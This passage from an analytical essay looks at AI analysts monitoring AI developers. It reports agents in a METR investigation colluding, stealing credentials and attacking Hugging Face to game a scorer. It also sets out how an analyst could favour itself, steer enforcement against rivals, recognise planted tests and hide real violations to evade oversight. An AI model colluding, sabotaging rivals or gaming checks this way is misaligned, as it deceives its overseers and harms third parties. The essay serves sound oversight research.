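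The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. An agent found working login details for the company online, and later found a way to make the company's servers release unrelated files. The agents mainly hoped to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 took part, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours and were still active. Wijk and colleagues write that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers.

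Recruiters appointed by the coordinator even persuaded some agents to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. The recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and told those that had already seen a flag illegitimately that they had no score to lose. These agents were easy to recruit because they thought they had already forfeited the reward for following the rules. An agency could create the same problem by retiring any analyst after a single false report, since an analyst that had already filed one would have nothing to lose by filing more.

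The incident is evidence against relying on isolation or large numbers to prevent collusion. The agents turned a tool they needed for ordinary work into a communication channel, and additional agents gave the attack more help. The small minority who didn't join the attack did not stop it. But the coordination was far from perfect. Agents duplicated work, got into conflicts and crashed their own machines, and by 13 July they had not found a general way to deceive the scorer.

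The incident shows much less about monitors. The agents under investigation were assigned to hack, not to watch one another. Many also faced the same obstacle, and one agent's success did not harm the others. A monitor that joined them would have had to abandon its own assignment. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, adds that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. A researcher also told the METR team that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so their cooperation may have come from that training. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards.

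Researchers have begun to study directly whether an untrusted monitor would collude with the model it watches, but only in controlled tests, not in surveillance systems.

### Copies of one model

Most of Drexler's obstacles disappear if the analysts are copies of one model. Copies that receive the same evidence and instructions will tend to make the same decision. If one copy would join a conspiracy with a probability of 90 per cent, the chance that 20 copies all join may be close to 90 per cent, rather than the 12 per cent it would be if they decided independently. They may not need to exchange messages, because each can guess what the others will do from its own inclination. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction therefore requires the least intelligence in this case, and differences in goals hardly matter. But copies of an honest model should all be honest, and testing one copy provides evidence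 about the rest.

The analyst and the watched system may also be copies of each other, as happened in METR's investigation. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were running on the same model. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description. The AI analyst's summary didn't make clear that this behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, since the other agents on the message board had approved it.

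Wijk and colleagues found no sign that either analyst had played down the deception on purpose. But they worried that reading so many transcripts of agents colluding might make the model more likely to collude too.

### Different models from one developer

Models from the same developer differ more than copies of one model do, but they often share training methods. The other agents in the attack, about 95 per cent of them, ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, and agents on both models used the same board and joined the same projects. Cotra's point about similar training applies more easily to two models from one company than to the armies of rival states. The developer could still create many of Drexler's conditions by giving the models different information and rewarding some for exposing others. An agency should not leave this to the developer if it watches the developer's data centres.

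Wijk and colleagues mention reports of incidents in which other companies' agents improvised message boards. These reports suggest that the behaviour isn't limited to OpenAI's models, but they don't show that agents from different companies would conspire with each other.

### Models with opposed aims

Drexler's case is strongest for analysts that really want to expose the systems they watch. For such an analyst, V is negative, so it would be hard to bribe. If it values exposing a violation at 60, a side payment that delivers 50 will not keep it silent, even if the agency offers no reward. It might, however, raise too many false alarms.

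It is difficult to give a model that aim. An agency can instruct one model to defend a data centre and another to accuse it, but if both are misaligned, their real aims may have nothing to do with these roles, and both might gain by working together. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection then applies again if the models are capable enough to recognise the opportunity and trust each other to take it.

If rival governments built their inspectors separately, the inspectors would probably differ more in their training than two models from one company. They would also have less to bargain with than the military systems in Cotra's scenario, which control weapons. If each could send out only a verdict, they would have little opportunity to negotiate, but they wouldn't need much. Each would only have to report that the site was complying and expect the other to do the same. If only one reported a violation,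 the two governments would have contradictory verdicts and a good reason to send human inspectors.

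## How could AI analysts steer enforcement toward rivals?

An AI analyst hostile to the systems it watches would be hard to bribe, but it could still use its reports for its own ends. It could search most thoroughly at the sites it wanted to harm, report its findings accurately, and leave the penalties to the authority. If most developers occasionally break a rule, the analyst might find enough real violations that it never has to lie.

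### Why an AI might have rivals

An AI analyst's most obvious rival is the model that might replace it. An agency will want to replace its analyst when a better model becomes available, and the laboratories the analyst monitors are training those better models. If the analyst's goals require it to stay in service, it benefits whenever enforcement delays one of them.

A misaligned analyst might be most threatened by the projects that its principal most wants to succeed. If the agency had a new model reread years of old files, that model might find violations that the analyst had passed as routine. A laboratory working on a reliable lie detector for AI would also put the analyst at risk of exposure.

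AI systems could also compete for chips, electricity and money. Closing one company's data centre would help an analyst that wanted these things only if the analyst, or a system it favoured, could obtain the resources this freed.

This argument is not based on observed cases. It assumes that an analyst has lasting goals and can work out how a rival's shutdown would serve them. The tests of leniency toward peers give some reason to doubt that an analyst would target rivals, since the models protected even AI colleagues they recognised as uncooperative. However, those colleagues were not due to replace the models.

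An AI analyst could also steer enforcement toward rivals without planning to. If one of the watched companies built the analyst, the analyst may judge that company's work more leniently than its competitors' work.

### Five ways to steer

Suppose developers A and B each produce 1,000 records that deserve a second look, and each set contains 20 real violations. The analyst regards A as a rival. It examines all of A's records and a random 100 of B's, so it finds 20 violations at A and about two at B. Every report is true, but the agency's officials will conclude that A breaks the rules ten times as often. They may then step up surveillance of A, which will produce more true reports.

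The safest way for an AI analyst to steer enforcement is to choose where to look, because nobody expects it to look everywhere. It can also require less suspicion before investigating a rival. For example, it might investigate a rival whenever it puts the chance of a violation above 5 per cent, but others only above 40 per cent. It would not have to write these thresholds down. Many of the investigations of the rival would find nothing, but they would still take up its time and damage its reputation.

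The order of cases matters when officials are slow. If each case takes them a week and the analyst puts A's 20 cases ahead of B's two, B has 20 weeks before anyone asks it a question. By then B may have finished the forbidden training run and released the model.

The analyst can also favor one developer through its choice of words. If neither A nor B has answered the agency's questions about power use, the analyst can write that A "has failed to explain" its power use and that B's explanation "is still outstanding".

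The last method, accusing A of something that didn't happen, is the riskiest of the five if inspectors follow up. To detect the other four, the agency would need to find out what the analyst left alone, for example by having people examine a random sample of records from both developers.

### Selective enforcement among people

China's anti-corruption campaign, which Xi Jinping began in late 2012, shows how enforcement can be selective even when its targets are guilty. When many officials take bribes, investigators can choose which of them to pursue.

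In *Personal Ties, Meritocracy, and China's Anti-Corruption Campaign* (2018), Peter Lorentzen and Xi Lu concluded that Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign was mainly a sincere attempt to reduce corruption that was undermining promotion on merit. But officials with personal ties to Xi Jinping appeared to be exempt from investigation, while ties to the other six members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body, gave no special protection. In *Weapons of the Powerful* (2017), Jiangnan Zhu and Dong Zhang found that competition between new provincial leaders and their predecessors could raise the number of investigations of senior officials by up to 20 per cent.

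Researchers cannot observe the corruption of people nobody investigated, so Xi's associates might in principle have been more honest than others. Even so, the first result is a useful warning that a system's overall record can look good while it exempts one small group, because it works roughly as intended for nearly everybody else.

The economic theory of regulatory capture explains why a regulator might act against competitors for a company, as well as overlook the company's own faults. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries seek regulation because the state can do things for them that they can't do themselves, such as keeping new firms out. He cited the American Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not admitted a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Each existing airline had a lot to gain from this, while each passenger lost too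 little to fight it, so the industry had more influence on politicians.

In Stigler's theory of regulatory capture, a regulator sells favours to an industry. An AI analyst with rivals would be both regulator and competitor, so it would have its own reason to steer enforcement toward them, even if nobody bribed it.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991) later applied Tirole's model of the bribed supervisor to regulators. In their version, a group has influence because the agency can hide information from the principal, so it has the most influence when it gains from the principal's ignorance. This suggests that capture should more often protect a friend than attack a rival. But their model, like the earlier one, leaves out forged evidence. It also omits a supervisor that chooses where to search because it wants somebody to be caught.

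An industry's capture of its regulator isn't always permanent. The US Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, although most of the large carriers had opposed it. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas, outside federal regulation, charged much lower fares, which helped persuade reformers. Officials who suspected an AI analyst of favouritism would need a similar comparison, made without the analyst's involvement.

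### Do language models favour AI-written text?

The experiments closest to favouritism among AI systems test only whether language models prefer text that they or other models wrote. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) paired human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films with descriptions of the same items written by five models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The models then acted as assistants and chose between the two, for instance by recommending one of two products based on their advertisements. They saw each pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever text comes first.

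A small group of people made the same choices without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often each side chose the AI-written version.

| AI-written text | Chosen by the models | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|
| Products, by GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Paper abstracts, by GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Film summaries, by GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products, by GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Paper abstracts, by GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
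| Film summaries, by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The human figures are a check on quality. If GPT-4 simply wrote better advertisements, people should have liked them too, and they didn't. But only 13 research assistants took part, six for each kind of text, so the 53-point gap for products is much more convincing than the 12-point gap for films.

The models might each prefer their own writing, or they might all share a taste for AI prose. To distinguish between these explanations, Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, compared how each model treated its own text with how it treated the other four models' text. For products, models chose AI text over human text 78.8 per cent of the time when it was their own and 77.5 per cent when it was another model's. Across all three kinds of text, after adjusting for some models writing better and some judges liking AI text more, the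 advantage for a model's own writing was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The data would almost certainly have shown an advantage of five points, but they can't rule out a smaller one.

Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and says the question bears on its business. The calculation uses Laurito and colleagues' public data, so others can repeat it. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

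If current models share this preference, it could affect an agency's work in ways that have little to do with rivals. An AI analyst might find a whistleblower's letter in clumsy human prose less persuasive than the company's AI-polished reply. The search tools that select documents for the analyst may have a similar bias. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) reviews earlier work in which such tools ranked AI-written passages above human ones with the same meaning. Bias in search could help or hurt a company, because one whose logs come up first in every search may get more scrutiny.

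### Self-recognition, quality or weak judging?

Other experiments find that models favour their own work, and researchers disagree about why. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that three models could pick out their own writing more often than chance. When the researchers trained the models to get better or worse at this, the models' preference for their own writing rose or fell too. The researchers took this as evidence that a model may prefer a text because it recognises the text as its own.

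A simpler explanation is that models prefer their own text because it is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, which have checkable answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. Strong models preferred their own answers more, but mostly because those answers were correct. When only one of two mathematics answers was correct and the strongest model, Qwen2.5-72B, chose its own, it was right about 97 per cent of the time.

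Qwen did much worse when the mistake was its own, choosing its wrong mathematics answer over the other model's right one 86 per cent of the time. Reasoning at length before giving a verdict reduced this kind of error.

Even the 86 per cent may not reflect favouritism. A model that gets a sum wrong may make the same mistake when it marks the answers, and so prefer the wrong answer whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by comparing a judging model's votes on its own answers with its votes on another model's answers. After this correction, only 51 per cent of the examples from earlier findings remained statistically significant.

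Later studies that Żatuchin surveys reached mixed results. Yang, Hu and colleagues tested 20 judges on pairs of equal quality and found that eight favoured themselves and nine marked themselves down. Awuni and colleagues never let a judge score its own output and still found that judges favoured models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) studied a setting where AI may work for both the applicant and the employer, and also found that the bias differed from model to model. The finding by Awuni and colleagues may be the most relevant to an agency, because an AI analyst is more likely to watch its developer's other models than itself.

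### Telling a model whose work it is

Most of these experiments hid the author's identity, but an analyst in a surveillance system would usually know which company it was watching. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how knowing the author affects a model's scoring. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then scored one another's choices on a seven-point scale. Because the models wrote nothing new, there was no writing style to recognise.

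When the choices were unlabeled, the judges' preference for their own disappeared once Chae and colleagues controlled for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge. They then labeled each set of choices, sometimes falsely, as the judge's "own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Sets labeled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average, regardless of who had actually made them.

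Eight of the ten judges also gave lower scores under the label "another language model" than with no label. GPT-5.5 is the clearest case, because it didn't raise scores for work labelled as its own but took 0.34 points off work labelled as another model's. When the ten models judged research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the score for feasibility. The labels' effect may therefore depend on what the judge is assessing.

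Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji found much larger effects with a cruder task in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025). They gave a model a list of words such as "love" and "war" and asked it to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each. When tested through their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 matched good words to their own names and bad words to a competitor's between 87 and 98 per cent of the time. The models also favoured their own companies and chief executives.

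The preference vanished when Lehr and colleagues used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which does not tell the model its name. The preference returned when they added a line telling the model it was ChatGPT. When they told it that it was Gemini or Claude, it matched almost every good word to that name. They report similar effects in evaluations of job candidates and AI technologies.

An agency could reduce an AI analyst's bias towards its own model by not telling it which model it is, though the analyst may be able to guess. But whoever writes the analyst's instructions could also make it favour a different side by adding a single line.

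### How far this is from targeting a rival

None of these experiments gave the judge anything to gain from another model's loss, and they measured praise, not accusation. To target a rival, an analyst would have to know which developer threatened it, see that a report would hurt that developer, keep up the bias over many cases and hide it. The evidence supports only the much weaker claim that models can distinguish themselves from others when told who is who, and that the distinction sometimes affects their judgement.

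A small bias can do a lot of damage if the agency flags only extreme cases. Suppose an AI analyst's suspicion scores follow a bell curve, and it flags every record that scores more than three standard deviations above the average. It will flag about 135 of every 100,000 records. If it adds 0.3 standard deviations to the score of every record from one company, it will flag about 347 of every 100,000 from that company, more than two and a half times as many. The company would look unusually suspicious to officials, and no single file would look unfair.

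### The outcome test

The agency could first count how often its analyst investigates each developer. The count alone proves little, because the developer investigated most may also break the rules most often. The economist Gary Becker suggested looking at the results instead, and *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) describes how researchers apply his outcome test to the police. If searches of one group turn up weapons less often than searches of another, officers are probably searching the first group on less evidence.

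Suppose an AI analyst finds violations in 10 of its 200 investigations of one group of developers, a hit rate of 5 per cent, and in 8 of its 20 investigations of another group, a rate of 40 per cent. If it had required equally strong evidence before investigating either group, one might expect similar hit rates. The lower rate suggests that it investigated the first group on much weaker evidence.

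Inferring bias from hit rates can fail because a hit rate is an average over all cases, while bias shows in the marginal case, the weakest one that still led to an investigation. This is called the problem of infra-marginality, and *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) credits Ian Ayres with the first detailed discussion of it, in 2002. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) gives an example in which officers search every driver who is at least 10 per cent likely to carry contraband. Their searches succeed 75 per cent of the time with white drivers and 50 per cent with black drivers. Comparing these hit rates would suggest bias, although the officers applied the same standard to everyone.

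A fair analyst could also produce hit rates of 5 and 40 per cent. Suppose it investigates every record with at least a 4 per cent chance of a violation. The first group uses unusual equipment, which gives 200 of its records a 5 per cent chance each. The second group has 20 records with a 40 per cent chance each, and the rest are plainly innocent. The analyst should find about 10 violations in the first group and eight in the second, as before, without favouring either group.

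The test can also miss real bias. Suppose the analyst investigates a rival at 10 per cent suspicion and a friend only at 30 per cent:

- The rival has 50 records at 10 per cent and 50 at 70 per cent. The analyst investigates them all and finds about 40 violations in 100 cases.
- The friend has 100 records at 40 per cent, where the analyst also finds about 40 violations. It ignores another 100 records at 20 per cent, which contain about 20 more.

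Both hit rates are 40 per cent, so the test finds nothing wrong.

Knowles and colleagues defend the outcome test by arguing that people adjust. If police search one kind of driver more, those drivers will carry less contraband, until every kind worth searching yields the same return and the average case is also the marginal one. AI developers probably watch their inspectors more closely than drivers watch the police, so they may adjust faster. But the argument only works if investigators, apart from any prejudice, try to make as many successful searches as they can. An analyst that wanted to tie up a rival in fruitless investigations wouldn't do that.

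Statisticians have tried to estimate the thresholds themselves. The threshold test uses search rates and hit rates from many places to estimate how much evidence officers required before searching people in each group, and researchers have applied it to tens of millions of American police stops. Another method, by Anwar and Fang, compares officers of different races. It cannot detect a bias that all the officers share, and an agency should expect its analysts to share biases if they are copies of one model.

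An agency will have few investigations of frontier AI developers to compare, because there are only a handful of such companies. Suppose the analyst investigates two of them five times each and finds one violation at the first and three at the second. The hit rates are 20 and 60 per cent, but if the four violations were scattered among the ten cases at random, a gap at least that large would appear about half the time. More investigations would reduce the role of chance, but with only two developers to compare, the agency still couldn't easily tell whether the gap came from the analyst's bias against one of them or from something unusual about that developer's equipment.

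The test fails if the analyst also writes the findings. A police search usually either turns up contraband or doesn't, but the analyst may be the only one to say whether a training run broke the rules. In the example of 200 and 20 investigations, if the analyst favours the second group and reports only one of its eight violations, that group's hit rate falls to 5 per cent, the same as the rivals'. This would erase the evidence that the analyst had been harder on its rivals. The agency can use the test only if someone else, such as a team of human inspectors, decides the outcome of each case.

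### When an accusation leads to sabotage

Deterrence by sabotage lacks the remedies of ordinary penalties, which a developer can appeal and an authority can reverse by repaying a fine or lifting a ban. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose an AI project if any rival believes that the project poses an unacceptable risk. A state could therefore lose a project because one rival is mistaken. If five states each rely on their own analyst, and each analyst independently has a 2 per cent chance per year of making a false accusation that its government believes, the chance of at least one such accusation is nearly 10 per cent a year.

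The analyst may not have to be very convincing. Let p be the probability that the accused project is real, L the loss from leaving a real project alone, and C the cost of attacking an innocent one. A government that weighs only these losses will attack if

p × L > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (C + L)

If a government thinks a rival's superintelligence would be as bad as a mistaken attack, it needs to be more than 50 per cent sure of the threat before attacking. If it thinks the superintelligence would be 99 times worse, it only needs to be more than 1 per cent sure. An AI analyst that wanted a competitor's data centre destroyed would then only have to make a remote possibility seem slightly less remote, which it could do with a selection of true but worrying facts and a modest-looking estimate. The risk of retaliation raises the threshold, so governments might demand much better evidence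 before a missile strike than before a quiet cyberattack.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect inspection to make such mistakes rarer, since it could show that a data centre runs only consumer services. They also want states to build data centres far from cities and agree in advance on what each step of escalation means. These measures would limit the damage from an honest error. But an inspector that wanted the attack would use inspection against the accused, because its verdict would carry more weight than a spy's rumour.

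Sabotage also removes the usual risk that inspectors will expose an invented violation, because a government that has secretly spoiled a training run will not send them to check. Training results vary by chance anyway, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, and some forms of sabotage leave few visible signs. The developer might see only a disappointing model, and it could not rebut an accusation it was never told about.

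## How much does a report of "no threat found" prove?

On most days, an AI-run surveillance system will report that it has found no threat. Unlike an accusation, that report gives officials nothing to investigate. How much it should reassure them depends on how likely a threat was beforehand, and on how likely the analyst was to report none even if there was one.

### What silence is worth

Suppose officials think there is a 5 per cent chance that a country is hiding a forbidden AI project. Their surveillance system would detect such a project 95 per cent of the time, and it never raises a false alarm. In 10,000 cases like this, 500 countries would have a project, and the system would detect 475 of them and miss 25. It would also correctly report "no threat found" for the 9,500 countries without one. Of the 9,525 reports of "no threat found", 25, or 0.26 per cent, would be wrong.

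Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result. If p is the chance of a threat beforehand and m is the miss rate,

chance of a threat after silence = p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

This calculation assumes that the analyst reports what it sees. Let c be the chance that the analyst is captured and would stay silent about any real threat, and let e be the share of threats that the system would miss even with an honest analyst. The miss rate is then

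m = c + (1 − c) × e

The table keeps the 5 per cent prior chance of a threat. The third column uses the original sensors, which miss 5 per cent of threats, and the fourth uses imaginary sensors that miss nothing.

| Chance of capture | Miss rate | Chance of a threat after silence | The same, with perfect sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.26% | 0% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 0.76% | 0.52% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
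| 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |

Even with a 10 per cent chance of capture, a report of "no threat found" lowers the estimated risk from 5 per cent to 0.76 per cent, so the system is still useful. Better sensors reduce only e, so they cannot bring the miss rate below c, the chance of capture. Perfect sensors would lower the estimated risk to 0.52 per cent. Halving the chance of capture would lower it slightly further than that, even with the old sensors.

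Asking the same analyst again doesn't get around this limit, because reports from one model can share a blind spot. After ten more searches, the risk would still be about 0.52 per cent.

Risk assessments in other fields have a similar weakness. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), which examines safety reports on particle-physics experiments, points out that the probability of disaster in such a report assumes that the report's main argument is correct. If a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is wrong, the second number matters far more than the first. For an AI analyst, c corresponds to the flawed argument.

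Nobody knows the value of c, and it may differ from case to case. In the formula, c is the chance of capture if there really is a threat, which could be much higher than the average chance. An analyst might report honestly on most countries but protect a project that runs copies of its own model. If officials put the chance of capture at 10 per cent overall but 50 per cent for a project of that kind, they should use the 50 per cent row when such a project is the threat they are worried about.

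A report of no threats across many sites can even be evidence that the analyst has been captured. Suppose one model watches 100 data centres, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of hiding a forbidden project. An honest analyst should find four or five, and would find none only about 0.8 per cent of the time. A captured analyst would always report none. Officials who initially put the chance of capture at 10 per cent should raise it to about 94 per cent after a clean report on all 100 sites. They might conclude instead that they had overestimated the number of projects, and a cleverer captured analyst would avoid suspicion by reporting a few projects it wasn't protecting. Still, an agency that records in advance how many violations it expects has a chance of noticing when too few are reported.

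### Why rereading the files is not enough

The simplest check on an analyst that reports nothing is to have people reread some of the records it filed as routine. The illustrative agency receives 10 million records a day, 10 of which contain a violation. If the analyst hid all 10, and the 100 reviewers spent each day rereading a random sample of 2,000 records, they would come across a hidden violation about once every 500 days.

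Reviewers are more likely to find a violation that leaves many traces. A training run that showed up in 10,000 records a day would appear in the sample about twice a day, though reviewers would still have to recognise it. For rarer traces, the agency needs violations whose location it already knows, which it can get by planting them.

### Three hundred planted violations

Suppose the agency plants 300 tests among the real records over a year, and the analyst reports every one. An analyst with miss rate m would pass all of them with probability (1 − m)³⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when m is 1 per cent. The agency can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the analyst's miss rate is below about 1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, n tests without a miss give a limit of 3/n, so lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 tests.

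This limit applies only to the analyst. A planted violation puts evidence in the file, but a well-hidden project may leave none. The tests also cover only violations that someone at the agency could think of. They would not expose an analyst that had learned to predict what officials believe, because officials know the right answer to every test they plant.

The limit also depends on the tests looking like real cases. Suppose a captured analyst reports whatever it recognises as a test and suppresses everything else. It passes only if it recognises all 300 tests, so if it recognises each one with probability r, its chance of passing is r³⁰⁰. The table shows what officials should conclude from a pass if they initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the analyst was captured. The figures apply if an honest analyst would report every planted case and a captured one would hide every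 real threat.

| Tests the analyst recognises | Chance that it passes all 300 | Chance of capture after a pass | Chance of a threat after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 0.26% |
| 99% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.29% |
| 99.9% | 74% | 7.6% | 0.64% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% | 0.76% |

An analyst that is right about 99 tests in 100 will probably be caught, because one mistake is enough to expose it, but a pass proves very little if the analyst is right about 999 in 1,000.

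A patient AI analyst could avoid being caught by a test if it reported everything it was unsure about and suppressed only the cases it was certain were real. Suppose a fifth of real violations contain some detail that no test ever has, such as a long correspondence with a supplier that other records confirm. An analyst that hid only those violations would pass every test, however many the agency ran, and its true miss rate would be 20 per cent.

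### Can models tell a test from real use?

Current models can often tell tests from ordinary use, but not nearly well enough to recognise 99 tests in 100. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts of AI conversations and tasks came from tests or from ordinary use. The collection contained 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from ordinary use. The score, known as AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of ordinary use. Guessing would score 0.5, and a model that never confused the two would score 1.

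The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025), in which scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the model acted as an agent. The 0.95 is more worrying for an agency, because an AI analyst that gathers evidence and uses tools is also an agent.

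An AI analyst that scores 0.89 at telling tests from real cases could hide some real cases and still probably pass every test. Suppose its estimates of whether a case is real follow two bell curves of equal width, one for tests and one for real cases. It could then pick out about 9 per cent of the real cases while mistaking only one test in 1,000 for real. If it hid just those cases, it would pass all 300 tests about 74 per cent of the time. The agency would then report a miss rate below 1 per cent when the true rate was about 9 per cent. The bell curves are a simplification, but they show why a middling average score doesn't guarantee safety.

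Some of the evidence favours the agency. When Li and colleagues asked six models about real transcripts only, the models wrongly called them tests in about half of their answers, though in some cases the question mentioned evaluation, which may have suggested that answer. An analyst that kept mistaking real records for tests would report many real violations in case they were tests. The agency could encourage this mistake by making its real records look a little artificial, which may be easier than making its tests look perfectly real.

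Writing style can reveal that a test is a test. Every judge in the experiment found transcripts written by Claude models more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The gap remained even after the judge had rewritten the last nine messages in its own words. If an agency used one AI model to write all its fake evidence, every test might share a recognizable style.

These figures measure whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. Li and colleagues treat the figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice by itself. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. A model could hide its ability by deliberately answering wrongly.

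Models sometimes mention being tested without being prompted. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 20 per cent of cases early in its training and in 80 per cent by the end. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. An agency should likewise be ready to refuse to certify an analyst that passes its tests but often mentions being tested. An analyst that never mentions tests may still recognise them, since Li and colleagues cite models that rarely mention being tested but whose behaviour does not clearly suggest they are unaware of it.

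### Paying a monitor to look

The most realistic test is a real violation that the agency has ordered. It could ask a cooperative data centre to carry out a small forbidden training run without telling the analyst, and the logs would then be genuine. Economists have studied what such arrangements do to a monitor's incentives, most directly Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*

The 2010 working version illustrates the problem with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night and report any mismatch. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, or for finding none, he can claim that result without counting the money. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

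Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till now and then. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on all other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to find out which answer will earn his wage.

Suppose Ann takes money on a share q of nights, and counting takes Bob effort worth 1. She pays him 1/q for correctly reporting a mismatch and 1/(1 − q) for correctly reporting none. If he doesn't count and always reports a mismatch, he earns q × 1/q = 1 on average, and he earns the same if he always reports none. If he counts, he earns 2 on average, or 1 after subtracting his effort. Raising both payments by the same small percentage makes counting his best choice.

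The payment for catching a test must rise as tests become rarer. If Ann takes money on one night in 100, she must pay 100 for a correctly reported mismatch, and if she takes it on one night in 10,000, she must pay 10,000.

Rahman cites similar real arrangements. Airport security services insert pictures of bombs into the X-ray images their screeners watch, and police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see who would hand them in.

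The contract works only under certain conditions:

- The monitor doesn't know which violations the principal arranged.
- The principal commits to the payments in advance and can prove afterwards what it arranged.
- The monitor wants the payments, and the principal can afford them when tests are rare.
- The monitor has no part in choosing the tests.

An agency could meet most of these conditions, but it can't be sure that an AI analyst wants any reward it can offer. The contract addresses laziness by giving a monitor with no stake in the outcome a reason to look. But an analyst that wants a forbidden project to succeed will look carefully anyway, and then decide whether to report what it finds.

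Rahman notes that the arranged event doesn't have to be harmful, and suggests that a worker could change the colour of his socks to see whether the monitor reports it. Similarly, the agency could hide a random code in every log and require the analyst to repeat it. This would prove that the analyst had opened the file, but not that it would report a violation it found there.

Under Ann's rule, Bob would also lose his wage if he reported a waiter stealing from the till on a night when Ann took nothing. This doesn't happen in Rahman's model, where the worker follows instructions because the contract rewards him for it. An agency can't assume that data centres will be as obedient. Before scoring the analyst, it would have to investigate every alarm about a violation it had not staged. Otherwise it would teach the analyst to report only staged violations.

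The contract fails if the worker and the monitor collude, as Rahman acknowledges. If the worker tells the monitor what he was instructed to do, the monitor can give the right answer without looking. Collusion would do more damage in a surveillance system. The AI systems in the cooperative data centre might tell the analyst about each staged training run, and the analyst could then report those and hide the real ones. The analyst would recognise 100 per cent of the tests, as in the bottom row of the table, without any skill at spotting them.

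Rahman describes payments that remove the worker's reason to share the secret for free, but finds that nothing can stop the monitor from buying it. He writes that a contract could withstand collusion if there were a second worker. The agency could also plant false data after the logs have left the data centre, so that nobody there knows about the test. But then it has to forge the evidence again, and the analyst may notice the forgery.

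### Checking what a state has declared

All these tests measure what an analyst does with the evidence it receives, but a violation may take place somewhere from which it receives none, as nuclear inspectors had to learn.

When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) clears a country, it claims both that the country's declared nuclear material is still in peaceful use and that the country has no undeclared material or secret sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains how the agency's methods differ for the two claims. For declared material, inspectors check a country's accounts by counting and weighing containers, fitting seals and cameras, and picking items at random so that nobody knows which ones are safe to tamper with. The IAEA aims for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the removal of the most sensitive materials from declared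 sites. For secret sites, it relies on satellite images, tips from national intelligence agencies and visits to suspicious places, and it cannot put a comparable percentage on its chance of detection.

Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons at secret facilities while inspectors regularly visited its declared ones. The extent of the programme became clear only after the 1991 Gulf War. A report that found nothing wrong with Iraq's declared material could have been accurate and still been almost no evidence about whether Iraq was building a bomb.

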